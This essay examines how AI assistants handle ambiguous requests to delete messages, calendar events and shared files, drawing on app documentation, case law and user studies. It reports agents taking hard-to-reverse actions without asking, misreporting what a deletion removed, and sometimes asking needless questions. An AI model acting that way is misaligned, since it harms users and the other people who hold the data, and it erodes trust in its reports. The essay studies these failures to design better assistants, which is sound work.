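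The assistant may also be missing a fact that changes the answer. Perhaps the user meant the coworker to read the complaint and now wants it off their own phone before their partner borrows it. Grice accepted at the end of *Logic and Conversation* that an implicature can be indeterminate. When a remark has several possible explanations, the listener can conclude only that one of them holds, and the list of explanations may be open-ended.

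But the assistant can be fairly sure whose copies to delete without knowing the motive, if every plausible motive calls for the same deletion. The user may be ashamed of the complaint, be afraid of the coworker or have sent it to the wrong chat, and in each case the message should disappear for everyone. The partner borrowing the phone is possible but far-fetched.

The old Dropbox folder is a harder case. A user who is short of storage needs only a local deletion, while one who is closing down the project may want the former colleagues to lose access too. "I'm running out of storage" suggests the first purpose, but if the user says only "Delete the old project folder," both are plausible, and thinking harder about the purpose won't tell the assistant which deletion to carry out.

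## The case for asking first

An assistant cannot work out from the old project folder's age, size and list of members which kind of deletion the owner wants. The owner can answer "For you or for everyone?" in a few seconds, and the reply is better evidence of what they want than any collection of cues.

The owner may have thought only about storage and not yet decided whether the former colleagues should lose their copies. If the assistant assumes the owner wants to delete for everyone, it makes that decision for them. Asking whose copies to delete prompts the owner to decide, much as WhatsApp's menu does for someone deleting by hand.

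The owner also has to answer for the result. A colleague who loses a file will complain to the owner, and when unsent messages became an issue in Kristin Fast's lawsuit, she was the one penalized. Whoever bears the consequences has a good claim to make the choice. Asking does less to protect the other people who share the object, because a sender who wants to destroy evidence of harassment will answer "everyone". It protects them only when the user had forgotten about them and cares once reminded.

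Asking also delays the deletion until the user replies. That hardly matters for the folder. The user who posted the complaint a minute ago is probably still looking at the screen and can answer at once, but if they put the phone down after making the request, the coworker could read the complaint before they reply. Deleting only the user's copy wouldn't prevent that either, so in this case the assistant could have helped only by acting on the user's evident purpose and deleting the complaint for everyone.

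### Agents with unclear orders

Courts dealt with this problem long before software existed. In law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and principals have often given orders that could mean two things. Judges still cite *Ireland v Livingston*, an 1872 House of Lords decision about a letter containing such orders.

The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) restates the rule that an agent who acts on an honest and reasonable reading of an instruction does not break the contract with the principal. In *Kinnear v. Powell* (Counsel Stack), an 1893 shipping dispute, a New York court said that a principal who gives ambiguous instructions cannot disown an act based on a permissible reading, adopted in good faith, by claiming to have meant something else.

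Taken alone, this rule favors inferring what the user meant over asking. If an assistant reasonably reads "Delete that message" as a request to withdraw the complaint, and the message disappears for everyone, the user has little ground to blame the assistant, because the user could have chosen clearer words.

But the agent must have acted reasonably, and a reasonable agent sometimes asks. In *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a banking dispute in the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Robert Goff said that when an instruction is ambiguous on its face, it may well be right for the agent to have the principal clarify it before acting, if time permits, "especially with the facilities of modern communications available to him".

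Faster communication makes it less reasonable for an agent to guess what an unclear order means. An agent who received orders by letter from overseas had a good excuse for guessing, because they might have lost the bargain while waiting weeks for a reply. By 1983 the agent could telephone. An AI assistant can usually ask its principal in the same conversation, so it rarely has that excuse. It still does when the user has stopped replying and the recall window is about to close, since Goff expected clarification only where there was time for it.

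Goff was also talking about ambiguity that the agent can plainly see. "Delete that message" seems complete to someone who doesn't know that the app has two kinds of deletion. But an assistant that has to set Beeper's "forEveryone" value to true or false can hardly miss that the user hasn't said which kind they want. The deletion command in Microsoft's calendar interface has no setting for scope, so the ambiguity is easier to overlook there and a failure to ask is easier to excuse.

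These authorities support asking but don't quite require it. In *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank*, the court ruled against the bank that had issued the letter of credit because it had unequivocally told the other bank that it would be paid, not because anyone had failed to ask. Goff's "may well be right" also falls short of a general duty. The Supreme Court quoted the remark in 2023, but the customer's instructions in that case were clear.

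The UK Supreme Court has described a dispute in which a customer telegraphed Westminster Bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The bank paid the cheque. In 1926 the Court of Appeal held that, in the circumstances, the bank should have checked with the customer first. The House of Lords accepted that the bank owed a duty of care but found no breach on the facts. Requests to delete can contain the same kind of mismatch. In "Unsend those photos, my phone is full," the verb means deleting the photos for everyone, but the reason only calls for deleting them from the user's phone. An assistant that notices the conflict should ask which the user wants.

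The Barclays case shows that a question can establish what someone wants without revealing that they want it because of a mistake. Fraudsters tricked Fiona Philipp into ordering the bank to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, in two payments. Before each payment, the bank telephoned her to check that she wanted to go ahead, and each time she said yes. A user can likewise confirm a deletion because they wrongly believe, for example, that all their colleagues have saved their own copies of the folder.

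The court held that when a customer's order is clear and authorized, the bank must carry it out promptly and need not judge whether it is wise. The same principle limits the case for asking first. A user who says "Delete it for everyone" has already settled the scope, so asking about it would only delay the deletion while more people read the message.

Agency law gives the other holders little protection, because it mostly determines who bears the loss when a principal and an agent misunderstand each other. The Supreme Court mentions a 2022 ruling that a bank's duty to look out for fraud by a customer's representative did not extend to the beneficial owner of the money in the customer's account, who was not a customer. The former colleagues are in a similar position, because they have an interest in the folder but the assistant works for someone else.

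### What a "yes" settles

If the assistant asks, "Should I delete this for you or for everyone?" and the user, only half listening, says "Yes," the user hasn't chosen either option. In Pochampally's trials with simulated tools, agents from eight models asked 227 questions and always got the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action."

Before looking at what the agents did next, Pochampally sorted their questions by what they asked for. The results depended heavily on the type of question:

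| What the question asked for | Agent acted after "yes" |
|---|---|
| Simple permission | 97.5% (117 of 120) |
| Permission mixed with a request for information | 75.0% |
| A choice between alternatives | 65.0% |
| Timing | 33.3% |

Of the 45 agents that did not act, only two refused. Another 20 requested information and 14 asked again, so most were still waiting for an answer that "yes" had not given.

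Pochampally's 65.0% is the share of cases in which the agent used the tool for the proposed action. It isn't a success rate, because a plain "yes" doesn't choose between two alternatives. The published totals imply 40 questions that offered two alternatives, so agents went ahead after 26 of them and held back after 14. Some agents may have reasonably taken "that action" to mean whatever they had suggested first. In the group chat, that would mean guessing whose copies to delete.

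When the assistant asks about scope, it therefore needs to name the options and accept only one of them as an answer. On a screen, it can show two buttons, "Just for me" and "For everyone". In speech, it can name both options and ask again if the user says "yes".

Another of Pochampally's experiments suggests that agents respond well to replies that name an action. In one task, an agent that asked about permanently deleting a draft report might be told to move the file to the Trash instead. In the messaging tasks, four of the five model families carried out the changed instruction in all 15 trials, and the fifth did so in 13. When the reply was a refusal, no agent took the forbidden action in any of 268 trials. Pochampally did not test replies that pick one of two named options, so the advantage of this form is a reasonable inference from these results.

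### Four ways to put the question

| Form | Example | What a short reply settles |
|---|---|---|
| Bare yes or no | "Delete this message?" | "Yes" leaves the scope open |
| Two named options | "Delete it for you or for everyone?" | "Everyone" settles the scope |
| Preview | "This removes the folder from nine people's accounts. Two of them opened it this week. Go ahead?" | "Yes" approves a global deletion; "no" may still allow a local one |
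| Local deletion with an offer | "I removed it from your chat. Remove it for the other seven too?" | Either answer settles the scope |

Two named options suit a message but can be too few for other objects. The Dropbox owner can leave the colleagues' access alone, unshare the folder and let them keep copies, or unshare it without letting them keep copies. Neither "for me" nor "for everyone" fits the accountant's misplaced tax return. In such cases the options should state the result for each person ("Keep your copy and remove theirs?"), and the assistant should accept an answer that isn't on its list. It should also leave out anything the app can't do, such as deleting a message "just for you" through a Telegram business bot.

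A preview gives users facts they may not have. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) recommend interactive "dry-runs" for consequential or underspecified tasks, so that users can see what an agent is about to do and correct it. For the old project folder, a dry run could list the colleagues who would lose access and show which of them still open the files, if Dropbox makes this information available to the assistant. Of the four forms, only the preview gives real weight to the other holders' interests, because it shows the user how the deletion would affect them. It also takes the longest to read, which is reasonable for a folder that several people may still use, but not for a message that the coworker could open at any moment.

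The last form is the local-first default plus an offer to delete the other copies. It saves time for users who only wanted a tidier screen, but it is wrong for apps where users can't remove the other copies after deleting their own, as Novak complained about Telegram.

### When people stop reading the question

The main objection to asking is that people get used to it. Someone who sees dozens of prompts a day may start approving them without reading (*approval fatigue*), and the prompts then slow the work without protecting anyone. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts, and that Anthropic presents the product's "auto mode" as a response to approval fatigue.

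The 93% approval rate could reflect fatigue, but users who read every prompt carefully would also approve most of them if the agent mostly proposed sensible things. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how often people approve actions they would have rejected on a closer look. The figure also means that users withhold approval from about one action in 14, which is a lot if some of those actions are irreversible.

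Scope questions should be harder to answer without thinking than permission questions, because a user who wants the assistant to continue still has to choose between two results. The choice can become a habit, though. Someone who has tapped "For everyone" on 20 mistyped messages may tap it again when the object is a shared folder. Options that name the people affected, such as "Remove it for Ana, Ben and seven others", are harder to choose by reflex than the same two buttons every time.

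In a study of Reddit posts, users reported AI agents taking serious steps without asking more often than they reported agents asking needless questions. Mittal and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and Georgia Tech, collected 163,487 posts from eight communities that discuss AI agents. They used a language model to find accounts of agents handling a task in ways the user hadn't expected. Of the 6,623 failures it found, 276 (4.2%) involved an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 (1.2%) involved an agent asking when it should clearly have gone ahead. One GitHub Copilot user complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, that a human colleague would have paused to ask.

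Complaints about acting without asking were therefore more than three times as common, but this doesn't show that agents make that mistake more often. Mittal and colleagues warn that people are more likely to post about unusual or damaging failures, and they used Reddit to identify kinds of failure, not to measure how often each occurs. Their survey of 73 experienced users supports this warning. They gave the users short descriptions of failures and asked whether they had run into them. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no relation to the ranking by how many of these users had experienced them, with a correlation of 0.031, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

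The same participants rated how serious each failure was, from 1 to 5. Needless asking averaged 1.93, significantly lower than the other failures. Acting without asking was among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and most participants were software engineers or researchers, so the exact scores matter less than the gap between the two mistakes. Noticeability is especially important for shared objects, because a user sees every unnecessary question but may not learn for months that a folder has vanished from other people's accounts.

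These ratings don't fully answer the objection, because participants judged needless asking as a single failure, while approval fatigue builds up over many questions. Each unnecessary prompt may be trivial, but together they may lead the user to stop reading them. But Mittal and colleagues counted a question as needless only when the agent clearly should have acted. In one of their scenarios, an agent kept presenting plans for code changes that the user had already told it to make. Asking "For you or for everyone?" isn't needless in this sense when the user's request could mean either deletion.

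An assistant that asks first can still keep the number of questions low. If a user is clearing out 30 old chats, it can ask once whether to delete them all for the user or for everyone, and ask separately about any message sent a minute ago. If it keeps getting the same answer, it can offer to remember it. The remembered answer should apply only to the kind of object the user was asked about, because a user who wants mistyped messages deleted for everyone hasn't agreed to delete a folder that former colleagues may still be using.

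## What each kind of deletion does and whether it can be undone

The local-first default depends on the user being able to correct the smaller deletion later. They might want their own copy back because the assistant removed the wrong message, or they might want to delete everyone else's copy too. Some apps allow only one of these corrections, and WhatsApp allows neither after the first few seconds.

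The table gives the rules for six services. The WhatsApp row follows Palat's *WhatsApp lets you delete a message on Web*, which describes the app in October 2026. Most of the Signal row comes from Signal's help pages, and the part about group admins comes from 2026 release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *github signalapp/Signal-Desktop v8.17.0*. The Telegram row draws on Telethon's documentation. The iMessage row describes unsending as Apple launched it in 2022.

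| Service | Local deletion removes | Global deletion removes | Who can delete globally, and when | What others see | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp (October 2026) | The user's copy | The message in everyone's chat | The sender, for 60 hours; group admins can delete other members' messages | A note that a message was deleted | Five-second undo for a local deletion |
| Signal (2026) | The user's copy, one device at a time | The message in everyone's chat, but not quoted replies | The sender, for 24 hours; group admins, for recent messages | That a message was deleted, and by whom | None given |
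| Telegram private chat (since March 2019) | The user's copy | Both people's copies | Either person, at any time | Nothing | None given |
| iMessage (2022) | The user's copy | The message in everyone's chat | The sender, for two minutes | A note that the user unsent a message | 30 days for a local deletion |
| Google Calendar | A guest's entry | The event on every calendar | The organizer | The organizer sees a guest's deletion as a decline | The calendar's trash |
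| Google Drive (since October 2020) | The file from a non-owner's Drive | Everyone's access, once the file leaves the trash | The owner, at any time | A file they can no longer open | 30 days in the trash |

Some apps have offered only one kind of deletion, as Skype and Facebook Messenger did in early 2018. Schnitzler and colleagues found that Google Hangouts users couldn't delete a single message without clearing the whole conversation. By 2022, according to MSPoweruser, Messenger let users choose between deleting a message for themselves and deleting it for everyone. An assistant that relies on what it learned about an app in training can therefore be wrong about which kinds of deletion the app offers or what their time limits are.

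### Five seconds to change a local deletion

After a WhatsApp user taps "Delete for me", they can no longer see or delete the message, but the recipient can still read it, according to IBTimes UK's *WhatsApp's new 'Accidental Delete' feature will save you from embarrassment*. To delete a message for everyone, the user has to select it in the chat, so they can't do this after deleting it locally, even if the recall window has two days left.

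WhatsApp added an undo option for "Delete for Me" on December 19, 2022. Before that, users who deleted a message only for themselves by mistake could not reverse it, according to iDownloadBlog's *WhatsApp's Accidental Delete feature lets you undo Delete For Me*. Firstpost reports that users have five seconds to undo the deletion before it becomes permanent.

Five seconds may be enough for someone who taps the wrong button and notices at once, but it is rarely enough when an assistant does the deleting, because the user has to read what the assistant did, realize that the other copies remain and reply. A screenshot in WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is announcing the ability to undo "delete for me"* shows that the undo is a pop-up button, so an assistant that works through commands would need an equivalent command to use it.

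This undermines the best defense of the local-first default, which was that the assistant could delete the user's copy and then offer to delete the rest. On WhatsApp, the assistant probably couldn't keep a promise like "I can delete it for everyone until 3:40." It could look for the message on another linked device, since Palat says each device keeps its own copy of the chats, but it shouldn't count on finding the message there. In a group chat, though not a private one, an admin might still be able to remove the message, but the user would have to point out the complaint to them.

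A mistaken deletion for everyone, by contrast, can be partly repaired. If the assistant saves the text of the user's own message before deleting it, it can send the message again. The new message carries a later time and appears below the deletion notice, and replies to the original no longer follow it. It is therefore a poor substitute if somebody needs the message as evidence, but it is good enough for "Dinner is at eight". So for an ordinary recent WhatsApp message, a mistaken deletion for everyone may be easier to repair than one for the user alone.

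In the earlier calculation, the threshold for deleting for everyone was high because users could correct most missed recalls. If they can't correct any, the threshold falls to 50%. That figure doesn't apply to a shared folder, where wrongly deleting for everyone does far more harm than it does with a text about dinner. But it means that on WhatsApp the assistant can't treat "Delete for me" as the safe choice when it is unsure. If it leaves the message in place and asks, both kinds of deletion remain available.

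Apple's Messages, by contrast, keeps deleted messages in a separate folder for 30 days, a feature added in the same 2022 update that introduced unsending. If an assistant deletes the wrong message from a user's own phone, the user can recover it during that time. A message can be withdrawn from everyone only within two minutes of sending, so it is hard to extend a local deletion to everyone later.

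Signal may give users another chance to delete a message for everyone. According to its instructions, people delete messages from each device individually, so a message that an assistant removes from the user's phone may still be on their computer. The user could then delete it for everyone from the computer within 24 hours of sending it.

### When the recall window closes

WhatsApp launched "Delete for everyone" in October 2017 with a limit of seven minutes. In March 2018 the company quietly extended the limit to one hour, eight minutes and 16 seconds, which MacRumors' *WhatsApp Extends Time Limit for Deleting Sent Messages to Over an Hour* (2018) notes is 4,096 seconds, or 2 to the 12th power. In August 2022 the limit became a little over two days (60 hours, according to Palat), more than 500 times the original.

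The longer limit gives an assistant more time to ask first. Under the seven-minute limit, a user who stepped away could return too late to delete the message for everyone. With 60 hours, the assistant can ask in the evening and act on the answer the next morning. On WhatsApp, the time limit is now rarely a good reason to act without asking. A better reason is that the coworker may read the complaint before the user answers, which a longer limit does not prevent.

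Elsewhere the limit can still be very short. HighBond's *Edit or delete a message* describes a workplace messaging tool that gives users three minutes by default to delete a message, though an administrator can extend this to as much as 30 minutes. After that, the delete option disappears from the menu. HighBond's "Delete" removes the message for everyone, so if the time runs out while a clarifying question is unanswered, the user may lose the only kind of deletion they had.

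WeChat was stricter still in 2018. According to Schnitzler and colleagues, users could recall only their latest message, and only within two minutes. On that description, someone who sent a quick apology and then asked the assistant to delete the original message would have been too late.

An assistant also can't always tell from the time whether a message can still be deleted for everyone. Palat explains that since 2021, each device linked to a WhatsApp account has connected independently and determined separately which options to show. A phone with the wrong time or an outdated app may offer only "Delete for me" while the same chat on the user's computer offers both options. If an assistant sees only "Delete for me", it should check when the message was sent and, if possible, look at another device before telling the user it's too late. Otherwise it may delete the message only for the user,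 which would also make it impossible to delete it for everyone.

### Meetings and notices

Deleting a calendar event can also notify the people invited to it. An organizer who deletes a meeting may be able to restore it, but can't recall the cancellation notices, and by then some attendees may have accepted other meetings for the same hour. If an assistant cancels the wrong meeting, it should restore the event and write to the attendees.

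Deleting only the user's own calendar entry is also visible to the organizer, because Google reports it as a decline. Suppose a user is invited to an optional briefing but plans to watch it from their desk and doesn't need the reminder, so they say, "Take that off my calendar." The assistant deletes only the user's entry, and the organizer learns that the user isn't coming. The user can accept again later, but the organizer may have already given the user's place to someone else.

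The number of calendars an event is removed from doesn't reliably show how much the deletion affects people. When a guest deletes an event, it disappears only from their own calendar, but the deletion also sends a notice that the guest has declined. When an organizer deletes last month's meeting, it disappears from every calendar, which may not bother anyone unless an attendee uses past entries to fill in a timesheet.

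### A month in the trash

Google Drive is the clearest example of a large deletion that is easy to reverse. Since October 2020, Google has permanently deleted trashed files after 30 days. Until then, the owner can restore a shared file, and everyone else keeps access to it. By contrast, someone who deletes a single WhatsApp message from one phone has five seconds to undo it.

The other people with access have no reason to object during those 30 days because nothing has changed for them, so the first complaint may come after the file is gone. An assistant that trashes the owner's file should therefore give the date: "Nine other people can open this file until January 4. After that it disappears for them too. Do you want them to keep it?" The owner then has weeks to answer, and the task isn't held up. The assistant should also ask again before the deadline, because the owner may have forgotten.

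Moving files to the trash works less well for a user who is running out of storage, because the files still count toward the owner's storage limit until someone empties the trash. Emptying it frees the space, but the owner loses the month they would have had to restore the files. The assistant should explain this tradeoff before it empties the trash.

Dropbox leaves less room for error with the old project folder. The former colleagues lose it at once if the owner unshares it without letting them keep copies. An assistant that has learned that trashing a shared file is safe in Drive shouldn't assume the same of another service.

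### Copies that stay behind

Deleting a message for everyone can fail even when the app isn't at fault, and Signal calls its version of the feature a "best effort". When WhatsApp launched its version, both sender and recipient needed the latest version of the app. The company warned that recipients might see a message before it was deleted or if the deletion failed, and MacRumors (2017) added that some might read it in a notification. 9to5Google quotes a similar warning for Google Messages that people in group chats who have older versions of the app may still see the message.

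After a deletion for everyone, saying "It's gone" is too strong. It is more accurate to say "I asked WhatsApp to delete it for everyone, but someone may have seen it already."

Copies can also survive inside the same conversation. If a member of the group quotes the complaint in a reply, Signal deletes the original but leaves the quotation. In January 2019, Line and Wire were unusual among messaging apps in removing the quoted text too. An assistant that finds replies quoting the message should tell the user, because the insult will stay visible under somebody else's name. Palat notes that photos and videos sent on WhatsApp also stay in a recipient's photo library if their iPhone saved them automatically.

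An app also can't stop a determined recipient from keeping a message. In October 2016, Signal introduced messages that disappear after a set time. Signal's founder, writing as moxie0, explained that the timer was for conversations in which everyone wants to keep less, "not for situations where your contact is your adversary" (moxie0 (2016), in *Disappearing messages for Signal*). Deleting a message by hand doesn't protect against such a contact either.

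AI assistants can also copy messages out of a chat. *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Signal began blocking them from taking screenshots of private conversations on iPhones and Android phones. Without such a block, a recipient's assistant might capture the complaint before the sender's assistant deletes it. The block may also keep an assistant that works by looking at the screen from knowing which message a Signal user means by "that message".

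These leftover copies weaken the case for deleting for everyone more than the case against it. The deletion works best against people who saw no reason to save a copy. Someone who trusted the chat to preserve an agreement loses the record, while a coworker who suspected trouble and took a screenshot of a complaint still has it.

### When a command leaves the scope out

When a command doesn't specify the scope, the result depends on a default that a programmer can easily change by accident. Telethon's own deletion function deletes for everyone by default. The library also lets programmers send Telegram's underlying request directly, and Telethon's *DeleteMessagesRequest* lists that request's "revoke" setting as optional, with a default of None. Without that flag, the request deletes only for the user. Replacing either method with the other therefore reverses the scope of every unspecified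 deletion, even though the user's words and the model's instructions haven't changed.

| Command | Scope setting | Result if nobody sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram's underlying request | "revoke", off by default | Local deletion |
| Telethon's deletion function | "revoke", on by default | Global deletion |
| Telegram's command for business bots | None | Global deletion |
| Google Calendar, deleting an event | None | Global for the organizer, local for a guest |
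| Microsoft's calendar, deleting an event | None | A cancellation to everyone for the organizer, local for a guest |

TelegramPlayground documents another Python library for Telegram that, like Telethon, deletes messages for both sides by default. The planned second version of Telethon keeps this default. Telethon's *Client class* warns that in private conversations and small groups, the delete function ignores which chat the programmer names and uses only the message's number. If the assistant supplies the wrong number, it can delete a message from a different conversation, by default for everyone there.

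Setting the scope correctly doesn't always limit a deletion to one user. Telegram has larger groups called supergroups, and a small group can become one. In supergroups, channels and secret chats, "revoke" is always true, according to the documentation for ExTDLib, a package for using Telegram's own software library. Turning the setting off likewise has no effect in channels and large groups, according to Telethon. An assistant could therefore follow the local-first default, set "revoke" to false and still delete the message for every member.

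Telegram's library returns only "Ok" after a successful deletion, so the assistant might not find out whose copies it removed. Telegram can't delete a supergroup message for the user alone. If the assistant sends a command to do that and bases its report on the command, it will wrongly tell the user that the other members can still see the message. To avoid this, it has to check what kind of chat it is in before it deletes, and in a supergroup it should explain this limit to the user.

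If a business bot tries to delete a message only for the user, Telegram returns the error "revoke must be set". An assistant trying to finish its task can mistake this for an instruction to fix the command, but setting the flag and retrying deletes the customer's copy too. The assistant should go back to the user instead, because business bots can't delete a message for the user alone.

The newer command for business bots avoids the error by having no scope setting. aiogram's *deleteBusinessMessages* describes two permissions a business owner can grant, one to delete messages the bot sent and another to delete any message. The owner can use these to limit whose messages the bot can delete, but not whose copies it can remove. A single command can delete up to 100 messages.

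Developers can prevent some of these accidents by giving the scope setting no default, so that a delete command fails if it doesn't specify a scope. But a setting that accepts only true or false would still push the model to pick one. A better tool would also accept "unclear", which deletes nothing and shows the user the two options. For a calendar, the developer could replace the single delete command with "remove from my calendar" and "cancel for everyone", and offer an organizer the first only if the calendar supports it.

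## What people expect "delete" to do

A programmer who sets a default scope for a deletion command is guessing what people mean by "delete", and so is an assistant that chooses the scope itself. The most direct evidence comes from a small German experiment with messaging apps. Most participants expected an unexplained "Delete" button to remove only their own copy, but when asked what they would like deletion to do, few wanted it to remove only that copy.

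### An experiment in a university cafeteria

In February 2018, Schnitzler and colleagues recruited students and staff in their university's main cafeteria in Bochum and gave each of them two chocolate bars for taking part. They randomly assigned people to WhatsApp, Skype or Facebook Messenger and collected 125 complete sets of answers. Each person sent a message from the researchers' phone, saw it arrive on a second phone and then deleted it. Before looking at the second phone again, they said which phones they thought the message had disappeared from. The researchers then showed them the second phone and asked whether the result matched their expectations.

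| | WhatsApp | Skype | Facebook Messenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What deleting did | The user chose local or global | Removed both copies | Removed the sender's copy |
| Participants | 39 | 41 | 45 |
| Said the result matched their expectations | 31 (80%) | 20 (49%) | 32 (71%) |
| Predicted the result correctly | 34 of 39 (87%) | 9 of 38 (24%) | 38 of 45 (84%) |

The gap between WhatsApp's 80% and Skype's 49% is statistically significant, but Messenger didn't differ significantly from either app. Schnitzler's team credits the gap to WhatsApp's prompt, which makes users choose between deleting for themselves and deleting for everyone. Familiarity probably helped too, since 34 of the 39 people in the WhatsApp group already used WhatsApp, but only 12 of the 41 in the Skype group used Skype.

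People made their predictions before they knew the outcome, so the predictions are better evidence of what they thought "delete" meant. Skype's button removed both copies without any explanation, and 26 of the 38 people who answered thought only the sender's copy was gone. Most Messenger users also expected to delete only their own copy, but they had been told in Messenger that this was all they could do. At least eight people in the Skype group predicted wrongly and then said the result was what they had expected, so even 49% overstates how well the group understood the button.

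The 87% for WhatsApp is also too high. It includes eight people who said that only the sender's copy was gone, but only three people had chosen "Delete for me". At least five must have chosen "Delete for everyone" and still thought the recipient had the message. So even when an assistant has asked the user to choose, it should say afterward whose copies it removed.

The Skype result gives some support to the local-first default, since about two-thirds of people took a bare "Delete" to mean their own copy. But they were predicting what an app would do rather than saying what they wanted, and their predictions reflect the apps of the time. WhatsApp's global deletion was four months old, and Messenger had none until Facebook added a short window for recalling messages, as Popular Science's *How to unsend messages you've sent via Facebook and other apps* reported. People who have since grown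 used to unsending may expect "Delete" to remove other people's copies too.

### What people wanted

Schnitzler and colleagues also asked which kind of deletion people preferred. Of the 125 participants, 54 (43%) wanted to delete the message from both devices, and 51 (41%) wanted to choose each time. Only 12 (10%) wanted to delete just their own copy. The other 8 (6%) wanted to delete only the recipient's copy, which would suit someone who wants to withdraw a message but keep a record of it.

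These answers favor global deletion over local deletion, but they also support asking. However, the 51 people who wanted a choice for each message had in mind a menu, which takes one tap. They might feel differently about an assistant that stops to ask whenever they delete something.

The WhatsApp group's result is more striking: 36 of the 39 participants chose "Delete for everyone". With so few people, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 80% to 97%. The setting also encouraged deleting for everyone. Participants had just watched the message arrive on the other phone, so the recipient's copy was fresh in their minds. The phone belonged to the researchers, so nobody was deleting to tidy a chat or free space.

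Most participants (86) saw no need to restrict global deletion, while 39 wanted limits. The most common proposals were to allow it only for unread messages (12 people) or only for a certain time (11), most often an hour. Five opposed deleting messages altogether, and two wanted everyone in a conversation to agree beforehand on whether people could delete from it.

Few participants asked for limits, perhaps because they answered as people who had just deleted something. Someone who had just lost a message might well have answered differently. Some participants still took the recipient's side. One said that recipients should be able to manage data on their own devices once it has reached them, which is close to the local-first argument about other holders. Another participant, however, thought deletion was pointless if the recipient could still read the message, which is the main argument for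 acting on the user's purpose.

### Why people delete

People's reasons for deleting help show how often they want an object gone for everyone. In Bochum, 42 people gave reasons clear enough to sort, and many gave more than one. The last column of the table is an inference from each reason, since the researchers didn't ask which kind of deletion would serve it.

| Reason | Mentions | Deletion that would serve it |
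|---|---|---|
| Correcting or rewording the message | 17 | Global |
| Freeing storage | 9 | Local |
| The message was inappropriate | 8 | Global |
| The message was out of date | 7 | Either |
| Regret | 7 | Global |
| Sent by mistake | 6 | Global |
| Sent to the wrong person | 6 | Global |
| Photos or videos | 3 | Local |
| Privacy | 3 | Either |
| Incorrect content | 2 | Global |

On this reading, 46 of the 68 mentions (68%) call for global deletion and 12 (18%) for local deletion. The largest group is people fixing typos or wording, which many apps now let them do by editing. If everyone in that group edited instead, the share of mentions calling for global deletion would fall to 57%. A user who tells an assistant "Delete that, I spelled her name wrong" probably wants a corrected message in its place.

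*If I press delete, it's gone* (Murillo, Kramm and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews by researchers at Google with 22 people in Germany about deleting emails and social media posts. Ten deleted emails because they were old or no longer needed, and ten because they had too much data or too little space. None mentioned removing something embarrassing from their email, although four mentioned doing so on social media. Most email deletion in this group was housekeeping, for which deleting only the user's copy is enough.

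The difference makes sense because deleting a sent email ordinarily doesn't remove it from the recipient's inbox, so people may be less likely to delete emails out of regret. Murillo and colleagues found that even the same person's reasons for deleting varied between services. An assistant that has learned what a user means by "delete" in a group chat therefore shouldn't assume they mean the same thing in email.

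The interviews also suggest that many people don't think about other people's copies when they delete something. Participants drew what they thought happens after they press "Delete" and explained their drawings. Across the email and social media tasks, only 7 of the 22 mentioned that other people might still have a copy of what they had deleted. The rest may have known this without saying so, since nobody asked them directly. But if they hadn't thought about the other copies, they had no preference about them for an assistant to infer.

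People seldom delete files. *Deletion Considered Harmful* (Englefield and Beale, 2025) asked 51 regular computer users how they managed material on a laptop or PC. On a scale from 0 (keep everything) to 1 (always delete what no longer has potential value), the median was 0.25. The medians for filing things and for dealing with them promptly were both 0.875. The paper suggests that people keep files "just in case" because they give more weight to the possible loss of something valuable than to the benefit of tidiness.

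The study covered people's own material, so it doesn't show what the owner of a shared folder means by "delete". It is more relevant to the former colleagues who share the old project folder. If they are like the participants, most would rather keep files they never open, so they might miss the folder even though nobody has used it for two years.

### How recipients react

Of Schnitzler's 125 participants, 97 wanted the app to show them whether the recipient had read a message, but 79 thought it shouldn't notify the recipient of a deletion. Some had expected a deleted message to leave no trace, and one of them said that the notice would create mistrust.

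Later research supports that worry. In *Oops* (2021), Warner, Lascau and colleagues surveyed 401 people about deleting messages, 70 about using deletion to deal with an error, and 68 about messages that someone else had recently deleted. Recipients who knew about a deletion could become curious and make up explanations for what was missing, and senders feared these would be unflattering.

Warner and colleagues also found that people knew about the feature but rarely used it, mainly to reduce confusion in the conversation. That fits the many corrections in Bochum, and it means that a recipient who suspects a scandal will often be wrong. When an assistant deletes a message for everyone because of a mistake, it can offer to send the corrected version at once, so the recipient understands the deletion notice. This would not work for the complaint about a coworker, because there is no innocent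 explanation to give.

### Telling a speaker to delete

People who ask a voice assistant to delete something are closer to an AI agent's users, because they have to put the request into words. For *Erasing the Echo* (2025), Cheng and Ramokapane interviewed 20 users of Amazon Alexa and Google Home speakers and asked them to delete their voice recordings. Thirteen tried by voice first, but only four of them succeeded on the first attempt. When one asked Alexa to delete voice recordings, it did unrelated things such as playing music. Part of the problem was that Alexa users have to turn on deletion by voice in the settings before it works.

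Nobody else held these recordings, so the participants never faced a choice between local and global deletion. But a single deletion could remove more than they realized. Deleting a recording also deleted its written transcript, and 15 participants didn't know that they had removed both. When asked to reset the speaker, one participant wondered whether this would also erase data from the rest of their Amazon account. They thought it should affect only the speaker.

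Some participants also doubted that a spoken request could be precise enough. One preferred to select entries in the app because an instruction to the speaker might not make clear which data they meant. Another wanted the assistant to respond to "delete my data" by asking whether to remove the voice recordings, the text or everything. Today's AI agents understand speech much better than these speakers did, but that isn't enough to determine which of several things a user meant if the user didn't say.

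Sixteen of the 20 expected more information about a deletion, such as what kind it was or whether it had worked. Twelve thought that deleted data was gone for good, while the other eight thought that someone could still recover it. *ExD* (2023), a paper on explaining deletion to users, cites other researchers who have argued that people often confuse "deleted" with "erased". An owner who believes that deletion is final won't look for a shared file in Google Drive's trash, so the assistant needs to say that the file can still be recovered.

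### How often "delete" means "for everyone"

None of these studies measures how often people who tell an assistant "Delete this" want the object gone for everyone, and no other published study appears to measure it. The Bochum results allow only rough guesses, and only for messages that people sent themselves. The share who want the message gone for everyone would be 92% if it matches what the WhatsApp group chose, 68% if it matches the reasons people gave, and 57% if people now fix typos by editing.

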